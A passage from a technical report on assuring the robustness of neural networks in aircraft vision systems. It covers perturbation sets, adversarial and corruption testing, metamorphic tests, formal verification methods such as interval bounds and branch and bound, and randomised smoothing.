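Verifiers can handle sets like this. *DeepCert* (2021) extended Marabou so that a single variable controls how much fog colour is mixed into the image. If the verifier finds no value up to the stated limit that changes the network's answer, the network is robust to that amount of haze. A uniform mixture ignores distance, and a more realistic one requires the distance to the object at each pixel. *PhysDNet* (2026) renders haze from laser distance measurements and fills gaps in them with the nearest reading. It reports that the result can look unnatural at the edges of objects and in the sky.

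*Deep learning for dehazing* (2018) notes that the Koschmieder model seems less valid in heavy haze, where most of the light comes from the haze itself. Even a close visual match may not be enough. In *Testing Between the Test Cases*, Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026) fitted the model to fog from the driving simulator CARLA, and it accounted for 85% of the variation in the road area. They still abandoned it, because their steering network reacted far more strongly to the model's fog than to the simulator's.

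Instead, they rendered each point of the route twice from the same camera position, once in clear conditions and once in fog, at night or in low sun. Their perturbation set contains every blend of the two pictures:

*x*(*s*) = *x*_clear + *s* × (*x*_condition − *x*_clear), for *s* from 0 to 1.

These sets cover two operating domains, a highway and an urban arterial road. The method satisfies premise 3 because the car is in the same place in both pictures, so the steering angle that keeps it in its lane is the same regardless of how much a person can see in the dark.

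They derived the permitted steering error from the lane as well. The lane is 3.5 m wide and the car 2.164 m, which leaves 0.668 m on either side. A constant steering error Δ*δ* carries the car sideways by

*v*² *T*² Δ*δ* ÷ (2*L*),

where *v* is the speed (8.94 m/s), *L* the distance between the axles (3.005 m) and *T* the time for which the error lasts. Setting this equal to 0.668 m gives a permitted error of 0.84 degrees. Most of these numbers are measurements or choices that a reviewer can check, but the researchers fitted *T* to the network's driving on the highway. Their figures imply a value of about 1.85 seconds. Because *T* enters as a square, a value 10% lower would raise the permitted error by 23%. They did reuse the same value on the arterial road without adjusting it, which makes it somewhat more credible.

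The blends are less physically realistic than the two pictures they are made from. Suppose full fog lets through 90% of the light from a nearby object and 10% from a distant one. By the Koschmieder formula, fog half as dense would let through 95% and 32%, but an equal blend of the clear and foggy pictures lets through 95% and 55%. The set therefore leaves out real thin fog and contains pictures in which distant objects are too clear. Similarly, an equal blend of a day picture and a night picture does not show dusk. Ghalan and colleagues also had to leave out rain, because CARLA renders it with random movement that two fixed pictures cannot represent.

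The same principle applies to camera position. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (2026) states its perturbation sets as camera rotations of up to 5 degrees and movements of up to 1 m. An engineer can compare those figures with the tolerance of a camera bracket, but can't do that with a limit of 0.03 per pixel. The networks did poorly. For traffic signs, the verifier did not confirm robustness in any case, for any of the six kinds of movement. However, it ran out of time on 178 checks, so it did not necessarily find a harmful view of every sign.

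For some requirements, a camera movement changes the required answer. If a network estimates an aircraft's heading from a runway picture, a camera that has slipped by 1 degree can produce the same picture as an aircraft that has turned by 1 degree. The network cannot distinguish the two cases, although the true headings differ. The requirement's error tolerance must therefore be large enough to cover the slip, or another part of the system must detect it.

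When no physical formula describes a realistic change, developers can learn a perturbation set from data. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes sets made by a generative model, which takes a picture and a short list of numbers and produces a variation of the picture. The set contains every variation produced by numbers within a given limit. Premise 3 then depends on the generative model, which is a second trained network. If the model sometimes removes the vehicle while changing the weather, the original required answer is wrong for those pictures.

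### Using human performance as the limit

When a network takes over a task from people, the perturbation set can include every alteration under which people can still do the task. Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, turn this idea into requirements that a program can check. Using a published checklist of computer vision hazards, they selected eight kinds of alteration, including frost, blur, noise and changes in brightness. To compare them on one scale, they used an existing measure of image quality that estimates how much of the original's visual information remains. Their score for visual change is 0 when people cannot notice the alteration or it improves the picture, and approaches 1 as the information disappears.

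About 2,000 people then saw pictures for a fifth of a second each and said whether they contained a car. Hu and colleagues sorted the answers by the amount of visual change and looked for the limit beyond which people did significantly worse than on the originals. The limit was a score of 0.84 for frost on ordinary photographs, 0.48 for random changes of colour and 0.98 for blur. The resulting requirement is that the network's accuracy must not drop while the visual change stays below the limit. A companion requirement compares the network's answers before and after the alteration without labels, so it covers only consistency.

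None of the 13 networks tested met the requirements with 95% confidence. However, those trained on the ordinary photographs lost only about half a percentage point of accuracy or less, while some trained on the small CIFAR-10 pictures lost up to 8 points. The statistical test was also very strict. ResNet50 was right on 99.5% of the original pictures. Given the spread in its results under added noise, it would have had to score a full percentage point higher on the altered pictures to pass, which would have taken it above 100%.

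The limits apply only to the kind of picture that people saw. On CIFAR-10 pictures, the limit for frost was 0.61 instead of 0.84, so a developer of a runway detector would need a new experiment with runway pictures. Pilots and drivers also usually have longer to look than the fifth of a second allowed in the experiment, and they see the scene move, so they might recognise objects well beyond these limits.

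The human limit is also an average, whereas premise 3 concerns each picture. At a visual change just below 0.84, people as a group still recognise cars about as well as before, but frost may completely hide the car in a particular photograph. The limit therefore supports a requirement on the network's accuracy over many altered pictures. It does not justify a worst-case robustness check, which requires the network to keep its original answer on every picture in the set.

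## What testing with perturbed inputs can show

Premise 4, that the network's output stays the same throughout a perturbation set, covers far more inputs than anyone can test. If each pixel in a 1,000-by-1,000-pixel image can keep its value or move one brightness level up or down, the number of altered versions has more than 477,000 digits. Testers therefore either search the set for a version that changes the output (adversarial testing) or sample the versions that a realistic disturbance would produce (corruption testing).

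### Adversarial testing as a search

To search efficiently, the tester needs a measure of how close the network is to a wrong answer. The usual choice is the loss, *L*(*x*, *y*), a number that is small when the network's output on *x* agrees with the answer *y* and grows as the two diverge. Training reduces the loss by changing the weights. An adversarial attack leaves the weights alone and increases the loss by changing the picture:

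maximise *L*(*x*, *y*) over every *x* with ‖*x* − *x*₀‖ ≤ *ε*.

If *y* is the label, the attack tests classification robustness. If *y* is the network's own answer on *x*₀, it tests local robustness.

The most common method is projected gradient descent (PGD). The gradient ∇*L* is a list of slopes, one per pixel, that gives how fast the loss rises as each pixel gets brighter. When *ε* limits the change to any single pixel, each step is

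*x*ₖ₊₁ = Proj(*x*ₖ + *α* × sign(∇*L*(*x*ₖ, *y*))).

The sign function keeps only the direction of each slope, so every pixel moves up or down by the step size *α*, whichever raises the loss. If a pixel is then more than *ε* from its original value, Proj moves it back to that limit. The full attack, described by Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, starts at a random point in the set and repeats the step, perhaps 1,000 times. It requires the network's weights, which a developer testing its own network has.

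### One step on a two-input classifier

Suppose a toy runway detector has only two inputs, the brightness of the markings, *x*₁, and of the asphalt beside them, *x*₂. It calculates the score

*s* = 3*x*₁ − 2*x*₂ − 1

and answers "runway" if *s* is above zero. On the reference input (0.60, 0.30) the score is 1.8 − 0.6 − 1 = 0.2, so it answers "runway", which is correct.

Let *ε* be 0.05. The attack must lower the score to change the answer, so the loss can be −*s*. Its slopes are −3 for *x*₁ and +2 for *x*₂, and their signs are −1 and +1. A step of 0.05 therefore darkens the markings and brightens the asphalt, giving (0.55, 0.35). The new score is 1.65 − 0.70 − 1 = −0.05, and the answer changes to "no runway". A step of 0.08 would first reach (0.52, 0.38), and the projection would bring it back to (0.55, 0.35).

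Each unit of *ε* can lower this score by at most 3 + 2 = 5, so the answer first changes when *ε* reaches 0.2 ÷ 5 = 0.04. If *ε* is 0.03, the attack fails, which shows that no input in the set changes the answer, because this classifier's slopes are the same everywhere and one step to the limit reaches the worst point in the set.

Random changes are much less effective. With *ε* = 0.05, only about 2% of the points in the set change the answer. The difference grows with the number of inputs. In a linear classifier with a million equally weighted pixels, the worst change within the limit moves the score about 1,700 times as far as a random change typically does.

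### Found failures and failed searches

If an attack finds an altered picture that changes the network's answer, anyone can confirm the change by running the network on that picture. Premise 4 is then false at that reference input, however the tester found the picture. Whether the network has also broken its requirement depends on premise 3, because the alteration may have changed the required answer too.

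A failed attack is weaker evidence than a successful one. In a real network the slope of the loss changes from point to point, so an attack can stop at a local maximum, or start where the loss is flat and have no slope to follow. In both cases it can miss inputs that cause errors, so robust accuracy measured by an attack is an upper limit on the true value.

The results for one network in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) illustrate how much the choice of attack matters. The network is right on 86.10% of CIFAR-10 test pictures. When an attack may change each pixel by up to 8/255 (about 3% of the brightness range), its accuracy depends on the attack:

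| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One step | 62.29% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 53.92% |
| AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks | 49.10% |

A developer who ran only the one-step attack would overstate the robust accuracy by at least 13 percentage points.

Because of this asymmetry, *On the Formal Robustness Evaluation for AI-based Industrial Systems* (Khedher, Awadid and colleagues) advises industrial developers to try a mathematical proof of robustness first. If the network or its input is too large for a proof, the paper recommends testing the network with attacks, and retraining it if they succeed.

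### Defences that passed their authors' tests

Between 2017 and 2020, researchers published many methods meant to make networks robust, and most of those that others re-examined failed. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) studied nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. The nine included every accepted defence that claimed to withstand an attacker with full access to the network, except two that came with proofs. Seven of the nine worked by making the gradient useless to an attacker. Athalye and colleagues broke six of these completely and the seventh partly.

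Making the gradient useless does not remove the adversarial examples. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel to one of a few brightness levels before the picture enters the network. A tiny change to a pixel usually has no effect after rounding, so every slope is zero and PGD stays where it started. An attacker can get around this by running the network with the rounding in place but calculating the slopes as if it were absent. These slopes are slightly wrong but accurate enough to guide the attack. Other defences altered the picture at random before classifying it, and the attack on those averages the slopes over many random alterations.

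Used alone, the six completely broken defences kept between 0% and 9% accuracy under the new attacks, and the seventh kept 55%. The other two defences used adversarial training, in which the developer generates adversarial examples during training and teaches the network to classify them correctly. One of them kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10. This result has held up fairly well, as the public leaderboard RobustBench lists a network from the same work at 44.04%.

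Athalye and colleagues also list signs that an attack is not working properly:

- An attack with many steps does worse than one with a single step.
- An attack without access to the gradient does better than one with it.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack misses.
- A much larger *ε* does not produce many more failures.
- With no limit on the change, the attack still fails on some pictures.

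The last sign is the easiest for a reviewer to check. With no limit on how much it can alter the input, the attack could replace a runway picture with a picture of an empty field, so it should always be able to change the network's answer. A test report that omits this check gives little reason to trust the search. Athalye and colleagues warn that the five signs may not catch every case, so passing all five checks does not prove that the search was strong.

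Testing practice then improved as more researchers used adaptive attacks, which the tester designs for the particular defence. Almost no new defences came with results from such attacks in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues examined 13 defences from leading conferences and reduced the accuracy of each to substantially below what was claimed, although almost all of the original papers had used adaptive attacks. They contacted the developers of every defence. One group did not reply, and all the others acknowledged that the attacks worked.

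Athalye and colleagues' count is more general, because it covers nearly all the eligible defences at one conference, whereas the 13 defences were selected to illustrate different strategies. Neither count is a failure rate for defences in general. But they show that competent researchers with good reason to test carefully repeatedly judged networks robust because their searches were too weak to find the inputs that made the networks fail.

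The new attacks mostly used familiar tools. The original testers had often reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without adapting it to their own defence. Some had also chosen a loss that did not track whether the attack succeeded, so even an image that maximised the loss might not fool the network. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues conclude that nobody can automate adaptive attacks. For assurance, a standard list of attacks is therefore not enough, and the developer should also explain why the attacks used suit this particular network.

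### AutoAttack, RobustBench and the best current score

AutoAttack addressed a more basic problem, that papers used different attacks with different settings. It combines four attacks, some of which need no gradient, and has no settings for the tester to choose. RobustBench ranks networks by their accuracy under AutoAttack, or under a stronger attack if anyone has found one. It also restricts which networks it accepts, to keep out defences that only hinder gradient-based attacks.

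Adaptive attacks still lower some of the scores. One network scored 75.28% under AutoAttack and 73.10% under an attack adapted to it. Another fell from 71.28% to 64.20% when testers added adversarial examples made for a related network. The largest relative drop was for one of the 13 defences from 2020, which sets all but the largest outputs in each layer to zero. Its score fell from 18.50% under AutoAttack to 7.40% after further attacks.

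*Auto-ART* (2026) automates checks for some of the warning signs. For example, it compares attacks that use the gradient with attacks that don't, and sets the threshold for a suspicious difference at 0.15. It also attacks each network under several distance measures, since a network that withstands small changes to every pixel may fail when a few pixels change a lot. Tools like this can expose a bad test, but they cannot replace an attack designed for the network.

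In April 2026 the best known robust accuracy on RobustBench's main CIFAR-10 ranking was 73.71%. The table adds the leading results for CIFAR-100, which has small pictures in 100 classes, and ImageNet, which has larger photographs in 1,000 classes.

| Dataset and source | Largest change per pixel | Accuracy on unaltered pictures | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (RobustBench, April 2026) | 8/255 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
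| CIFAR-100 (RobustBench, April 2026) | 8/255 | 75.22% | 42.66% |
| ImageNet (Bunzel, July 2026) | 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% |

The ImageNet figure is an AutoAttack score from *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026). It may be too high, because the network uses the same method as the CIFAR-10 network whose score fell from 75.28% to 73.10%. *VanillaBench* also reports that the newest network on RobustBench dates from 2024, so there may be better networks that nobody has submitted.

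### What 73.71% would mean as a pass rate

Suppose a requirement said that, for each test picture, the network shall give the labelled class on every version within 8/255. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test pictures, and the leading network's results divide them as follows:

| Result | Pictures |
|---|---|
| Wrong on the unaltered picture | 632 |
| Right on the unaltered picture, but an attack changed the answer | 1,997 |
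| Right, and no attack has yet changed the answer | 7,371 |

At least 2,629 pictures therefore fail. If the requirement allowed at most 5% to fail, the network would definitely miss it, because stronger attacks can only add failures. A score of 96% wouldn't establish that a network meets the requirement, since a later attack might bring the score below 95%.

Like any measure of robust accuracy, the score combines premises 2 and 4 and is not an estimate of how often the network would fail in use.

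Robust networks also tend to be less accurate on unaltered pictures. Bunzel compared 30 robust ImageNet networks with ordinarily trained networks of the same design and found that the robust ones were on average 8.5 percentage points less accurate. On CIFAR-10, the leading robust network gets 632 unaltered pictures wrong, while the best ordinary network, which has a different design, gets about 50 wrong. A developer who trains for robustness to support premise 4 may therefore weaken premise 2, and has to decide which kind of error matters more for the aircraft.

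### Corruption tests

Many requirements concern how well the network performs under conditions such as blur or rain, which a corruption test measures more directly. The tester applies each disturbance to labelled pictures at several strengths and measures the network's accuracy. *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (Wang, Ai and colleagues, 2024) lists blur, rain, snow, changes in brightness, flipped images and transmission errors as typical disturbances.

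Such a test measures how often the network is correct under the types and strengths of corruption that the tester chose. The result can directly support a requirement such as "at least 95% correct in snow up to this density" if the artificial snow resembles real snow and does not hide the object. It cannot establish premise 4, which concerns the worst case.

The requirement should set a minimum accuracy for each condition, because an average can hide a weakness in one of them, as it can with unaltered pictures. For example, a hypothetical detector that is right on 99% of pictures in each of blur, rain, noise and low sun, but only 79% in snow, would average 95% across the five conditions.

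Mirrored images may need new labels. A mirrored car is still a car, but a mirrored sign may be unreadable, and an aircraft pointing left of the centreline points right of it in the mirrored image.

### Metamorphic tests

Metamorphic testing makes use of such predictable changes in the answer. The tester specifies how the outputs on two related inputs should differ, and does not need to know the right answer for either. For a network *F* that estimates the angle between the aircraft and the centreline, one relation is

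*F*(mirrored picture) = −*F*(original picture).

In practice, the tester would allow a small tolerance. Local robustness is the simplest metamorphic relation, in which the two outputs must be equal. The label-free requirement of Hu and colleagues is also metamorphic, since it compares a network's answers before and after the input is altered.

These relations extend the earlier argument to cases where the required answer changes. If *x*′ is the altered input and *g* is the rule for how the answer should change, then

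*N*(*x*′) = *g*(*N*(*x*₀)) = *g*(*y*(*x*₀)) = *y*(*x*′).

The metamorphic test supports the first equality, and a correct answer on the reference input gives the second. The third is a claim about the requirement, and Premise 3 is now the claim that *g* is the right rule. A network that outputs the same non-zero angle for every picture passes a local robustness check but fails the mirror test.

A network can pass a metamorphic test and still give wrong outputs. For example, a network that always reports twice the true angle passes the mirror test. To catch it, a tester could turn the simulated aircraft by 1 degree and require the estimate to change by 1 degree. A network that always adds 5 degrees passes this turning test but fails the mirror test, so the two tests together catch both faults. They would still miss a network whose estimate is always 1 degree too far towards a row of buildings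 beside the runway, because mirroring the picture moves the buildings to the other side and so reverses the error too. Only a comparison with the true angle would reveal this error.

Paraphrase tests apply the same idea to language models. Suppose a model that assists aircraft mechanics must give the torque limit stated in the manual. A tester can ask "What is the torque limit for this bolt?" and "How tightly may I fasten this bolt?" and require the same number both times. If the numbers differ, the tester knows without checking the manual that at least one is wrong. Matching numbers don't show that the answer is correct, because the model could be wrong both times.

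Premise 3 needs checking here too, because a small change of wording can change the meaning. "May the aircraft depart with this pump inoperative?" and "May the aircraft depart with this pump removed?" look like paraphrases, but the correct answers under a manual might differ, so someone who knows the manual has to approve the pairs. The output of many language models is also partly random, so the tester should ask each question several times to separate the effect of the wording from random variation. As with pictures, one confirmed failure is conclusive, but consistent answers to 50 wordings don't show that the model would answer other wordings consistently.

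### Runway signs: tests derived from requirements

Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, in *Toward Design Assurance of Machine-Learning Airborne Systems*, illustrate DO-178C-style testing of a neural network with a hypothetical system that finds airport signs in pictures from a camera on a taxiing aircraft. They put the network at level D if it is used to read signs aloud to the pilot, level C if it is used to brake automatically at a "do not enter" sign, and level B or A if it is used to guide an autonomous aircraft.

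The requirements for the network derive from those for the whole system but are more exact. For example, the system must recognise signs less than 75 m away, and the network must recognise signs between 10 and 30 pixels high. The network must also work in normal light and clear visibility, with a precision above 95%. These numbers are arbitrary and serve as illustration.

For the normal-range tests, they randomly set aside 30% of 500 pictures from a flight simulator. A detection counted as correct if the network named the right class of sign and its box overlapped the true box by more than half. For the robustness tests, they went through the requirements and added pictures that violate the conditions in them:

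| Requirement | Abnormal input | Accepted output |
|---|---|---|
| Detect airport signs | Objects with text on them that are not signs | No detection |
| Operate in normal light and clear visibility | A sign in low light or poor visibility | No detection, or a correct one |

The test pictures were sorted into folders named after the requirements, so a reviewer could confirm that each requirement had tests. The tests also included about 50 frames from videos of real taxiing aircraft. The network's average precision on the simulated and real pictures combined was above 99%.

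These are robustness tests in DO-178C's sense, with an expected result for each input. None of them searches for an adversarial example or checks that the output stays the same throughout a perturbation set, so they provide no direct evidence for premise 4. A detector that never reported a sign would pass every robustness test, because reporting no sign is acceptable in all of them, but it would fail the normal-range tests.

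The precision that Dmitriev and colleagues report does not account for false detections, because they define it as the number of correct detections divided by the number of signs actually present, a measure usually called recall. A detector that found every real sign and also reported some that weren't there would score 100% on the normal-range tests. They also examined failures on the simulated test pictures, corrected the data and retrained the network until it passed, so those pictures were no longer an independent test. Many failures came from too few training pictures of some condition or from wrongly drawn boxes in the data.

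As in their earlier analysis, Dmitriev and colleagues claim compliance only for level D, where the objectives on structural coverage and low-level requirements do not apply. For levels A to C, they are considering measures of neuron coverage, simulated taxiing scenarios, and a monitor that raises an alarm when the activations of the network's units leave the range recorded on normal inputs. Another option is adding a second, differently designed component, so that a level C function could use a network developed to level D. Adding more dark or foggy pictures to the test set would not meet the objectives that level D omits, because such pictures test the high-level requirements, which the level D tests already cover.

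## What a mathematical proof of robustness can show

A failed attack leaves open whether an untried input in the set would change the network's answer. A verifier can settle this by calculating limits on the network's output that hold for every input in the set, rather than trying pictures one at a time. If every output within those limits gives the same answer, the verifier has proved premise 4 at that reference input.

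### Interval bounds

A network with two inputs and two hidden units is small enough to verify by hand:

*h*₁ = ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂), *h*₂ = ReLU(*x*₁ + *x*₂), margin = *h*₂ − *h*₁.

ReLU (rectified linear unit) is a common fixed function that turns negative values into zero. In this example, the network answers "runway" when the margin is above zero. On the reference input (1, 0.5), *h*₁ is 0.5, *h*₂ is 1.5 and the margin is 1.

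If each input may change by up to 0.2, *x*₁ lies between 0.8 and 1.2 and *x*₂ between 0.3 and 0.7. Interval bound propagation carries these ranges through the network:

1. *x*₁ − *x*₂ is at least 0.8 − 0.7 = 0.1 and at most 1.2 − 0.3 = 0.9, so *h*₁ lies between 0.1 and 0.9.
2. *x*₁ + *x*₂ lies between 1.1 and 1.9, and so does *h*₂.
3. The margin is at least 1.1 − 0.9 = 0.2.

These three steps prove that the network outputs "runway" for every one of the infinitely many inputs in the set. In a larger network, the program does the same at every layer. To find a unit's lowest possible value, it multiplies each positive weight by the lower limit of its input and each negative weight by the upper limit, then adds the results and the bias. In *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) describe this method as needing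 little computation but becoming less accurate as networks get deeper.

The inaccuracy appears even in the small network when the inputs may change by 0.3. Then *h*₁ can reach 1.3 − 0.2 = 1.1 and *h*₂ can fall to 0.7 + 0.2 = 0.9, so the interval bound on the margin is −0.2 and the proof fails, although the true minimum is 0.4. The bound is too low because it uses *x*₁ = 1.3 for one unit and *x*₁ = 0.7 for the other, and no input has both values.

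### Splitting into cases

With changes of up to 0.3, *x*₁ − *x*₂ runs from −0.1 to 1.1, so *h*₁ is active (above zero) for some inputs and inactive for others. Treating the two cases separately gives a proof:

- If *h*₁ is active, it equals *x*₁ − *x*₂. The margin is (*x*₁ + *x*₂) − (*x*₁ − *x*₂) = 2*x*₂, which is at least 0.4.
- If *h*₁ is inactive, it equals zero. The margin is *x*₁ + *x*₂, which is at least 0.9.

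Every input falls under one of the cases, so the margin is never below 0.4. Splitting works here because the verifier also keeps the formulas in terms of the original inputs, which lets *x*₁ cancel. Interval bounds alone would still give a lower bound of −0.2 in the active case.

Modern verifiers try to avoid splitting by enclosing each uncertain unit between straight lines. CROWN, the best-known method of this kind, uses the upper line

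ReLU(*z*) ≤ *u*(*z* − *l*) ÷ (*u* − *l*),

where *z* is the unit's input and *l* and *u* are its lower and upper limits. For *h*₁ these are −0.1 and 1.1. Substituting the line for *h*₁ gives a margin of at least 0.083*x*₁ + 1.917*x*₂ − 0.092, and the lowest value of this expression in the set is 0.35. This proves robustness without a split. Larger changes eventually defeat this method too:

| Largest change per input | Interval bound on margin | Linear bound | Bound after splitting | True minimum |
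|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | no split needed | 0.6 |
| 0.3 | −0.2 | 0.35 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 0.45 | −0.8 | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.6 | −1.4 | −0.55 | −0.2 | −0.2 |

In the last row, the input (1, −0.1) gives *h*₁ = 1.1 and *h*₂ = 0.9, so the answer changes and no method could prove that it stays the same.

Branch and bound automates this procedure. *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how the program first calculates a bound for the whole problem. If the bound is too low, the program picks a ReLU unit, creates one subproblem where the unit is active and one where it is inactive, and calculates a new bound for each. It keeps splitting the subproblems it has not yet proved, and the proof is finished when none remain.

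### Soundness and completeness

Interval and linear bounds are sound because the true margin is never below the calculated one. They are also incomplete, since a negative bound can mean either that the network is not robust or that the bound is too loose. In the table, the interval bound is negative at both 0.3 and 0.6, but the network's answer changes only at 0.6.

Branch and bound can be complete for ReLU networks. Once the program has fixed every uncertain unit as active or inactive, the network is a linear formula and the program can find its exact minimum. In practice, developers set a time limit, so even a complete verifier sometimes returns "unknown".

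An incomplete verifier wastes effort without harming an assurance argument, but an unsound one can introduce a false statement into it. Some tools that report properties as proved are unsound. SobolBox, a tool in the field's 2026 annual competition, estimated the range of a network's outputs from samples and answered that a property held if it found no violation in that range. Its developer describes these answers as "high-confidence but unsound". An applicant who cites a tool's result for premise 4 should therefore say which method produced it.

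### What a proof costs

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, explain why verification is hard. A network with *n* ReLU units has up to 2ⁿ combinations of active and inactive units, and the problem is NP-complete, so nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. A verifier does not have to check both states of a unit that cannot change state within the perturbation set. In the small network, *h*₁ is always active when the inputs change by at most 0.2, but not when they change by up to 0.3. According to Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen (2025), in *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, the computation required grows exponentially with the number of units that can change state. Thirty such units allow more than a billion combinations.

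The time a check takes is hard to predict. Katz and colleagues checked one of the collision-avoidance networks for ACAS Xu, which has 300 ReLU units and five inputs. They tested whether slight changes to the inputs could move the output scores past each of three limits. At one reference input, their program took five seconds to find a violation of the strictest limit but more than ten hours to prove that the loosest one held. At another, it proved that all three held, taking 12 to 21 minutes for each.

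Good bounds eliminate most combinations. Ren and colleagues report search trees of 163 to 2,535 subproblems for five networks that classify digits or small photographs. Because bounds usually improve at each split, their method skips several splits at a time and searches for the point where the proof first succeeds, which reduced the average time by 17% to 30%. Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen verify groups of pictures that the network processes in similar ways, which made verification 2.3 times as fast on average. These savings help a developer with thousands of test pictures, but they don't remove the exponential growth.

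Memory is another limit. Vorobyov and Ilyushin calculate that a single layer with 4,096 inputs and 262,144 neurons needs about 4 GB for its weights, before the verifier stores any bounds. They reduced peak memory by 34% to 39% on wide networks by spreading the weights over two graphics processors, without changing the bounds. Another of their methods divides the calculation and saves more memory, but it substitutes interval bounds in some places. For one six-layer network, the resulting bounds were still sound but looser by more than 700 units, and probably too loose to prove anything useful.

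### The scale of verification in 2026

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) has compared verifiers every year since 2020. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists 13 tools and 3,618 problems. α,β-CROWN, which combines linear bounds with branch and bound on a graphics processor, came first. A deliberately simple tool that runs an attack and then tries linear bounds, without branch and bound, came ninth.

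The largest network in the competition has 138 million parameters (weights and biases). This figure says little about what tools can prove, since it describes a problem that somebody posed and some of the problems for this network change only a single pixel. These are some of the other networks:

| Task | Parameters | Perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| Small photographs, with a vision transformer | 68,000–76,000 | Every pixel, by up to 1/255 |
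| Small photographs in 100 classes | 2.5–3.8 million | Small changes to the pixels |
| Indoor objects seen by a moving camera | 466,000–7.4 million | For example, movement of 0.01 mm or rotation of 0.00025 degrees |
| Remaining life of an aircraft component | 60,000–262,000 | 2 to 16 of the sensor inputs, by 5% to 40% |

The transformers are much smaller than those in ordinary use and classify only about 60% of unaltered pictures correctly. The camera movements are far smaller than the play in a real camera mount, so a proof that covers them supports premise 4 only for a perturbation set that no aircraft requirement would specify.

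For one of the benchmarks, Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University trained networks specifically to make proofs easier. He then ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test pictures per network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds for each:

| Pictures and largest change per pixel | Network | Right on unaltered picture | Right and proved robust | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
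| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |

A timeout neither proves nor disproves robustness. The wide network's true robust accuracy at 2/255 could therefore be as high as 74.61%, and the standard network's as high as 72.62%, so these results do not establish which of the two is more robust.

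At 8/255, the proved accuracy is 35.49%, less than half of the 73.71% that the leading network on RobustBench scored under attack. A better attack could lower the 73.71% but not the 35.49%, if the verifier is sound. Making robustness provable reduced the network's accuracy on unaltered pictures, 43% of which it gets wrong. For an aircraft function, that failure of premise 2 would matter more than the stronger evidence for premise 4.

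### Proofs of global robustness

All these proofs are local. Global robustness, which covers every pair of nearby inputs in a region, is much harder to prove.

The usual way to prove global robustness is to give the verifier two copies of the network, one for each input, and limit the distance between the inputs. This doubles the number of units. The input region is also larger than a local perturbation set, so more units can change state. In 2017, the program that Katz and colleagues used could prove local robustness for networks of several hundred units, but global robustness only for networks of a few dozen units.

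Newer methods calculate bounds on the *difference* between the two copies. Suppose both inputs of the small network lie between 0 and 1, and each may change by at most *ε*. Separate interval bounds put the margin between −1 and 2 in each copy, so they allow a difference of up to 3, however small *ε* is. Bounding the differences directly shows that *x*₁ − *x*₂ and *x*₁ + *x*₂ can each change by at most 2*ε*. A ReLU never enlarges a difference, so this gives a bound of 4*ε* on the change in the margin, compared with a true maximum of 2*ε*.

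Fukuda and colleagues tighten such bounds by splitting on whether a difference is positive or negative. Their method solved more of 817 problems, which included ACAS Xu and traffic sign networks, than methods that split individual units. The method is incomplete, so a violation it reports may be a false alarm. Global verifiers still handle much smaller networks than local verifiers do. VNN-COMP's new file format can describe several copies of a network, which should make such problems easier to compare.

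### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing works for networks of any size because it doesn't analyse their units. It turns a network *N* into a new classifier, *G*. To classify a picture *x*, *G* makes many copies of it, adds normally distributed random noise with standard deviation *σ* to every pixel, runs *N* on each noisy copy, and returns the most frequent answer.

Let *p* be the probability that *N* gives this answer on a noisy copy. If *p* is above 0.5, the answer of *G* cannot change within an L2 distance of

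*R* = *σ* × Φ⁻¹(*p*).

Φ⁻¹(*p*) is the point, in standard deviations from the mean, below which a share *p* of a normal distribution lies. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved the formula for the radius in 2019. With *σ* = 0.5 and *p* = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(*p*) is about 2.33 and the radius is about 1.16.

The formula holds because a small change to the picture shifts the cloud of noisy copies only slightly. A change of L2 size *r* moves the cloud by *r*/*σ* standard deviations, so the probability of the original answer can fall no lower than Φ(2.33 − *r*/*σ*), where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard normal distribution below *x*. At a distance of 0.5, the original answer has a probability of at least 91%. At 1.16, the guaranteed minimum falls to 50%, and another answer could replace it.

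In a greyscale image of a million pixels, a radius of 1.16 covers changing one pixel from white to black, but not changing two that way or changing every pixel by 0.02. The method can handle large images, but the certificate may cover very few of the changes a camera makes to them.

Nobody knows *p* exactly, so the developer estimates it from samples. If *N* gives the same answer on 688 noisy copies, the developer can conclude with 99.9% confidence that *p* is at least 0.99. The confidence level refers to this sampling step. If *p* were really below 0.99, 688 identical answers would occur less than once in 1,000 attempts. The 99.9% figure is not the probability that *G* answers correctly on an altered picture, nor does it give a failure rate in flight. If *p* is at least 0.99, the certificate holds for every picture within the radius. But a developer who certifies 10,000 pictures at this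 confidence level should expect up to about 10 certificates to be based on an overestimate of *p*.

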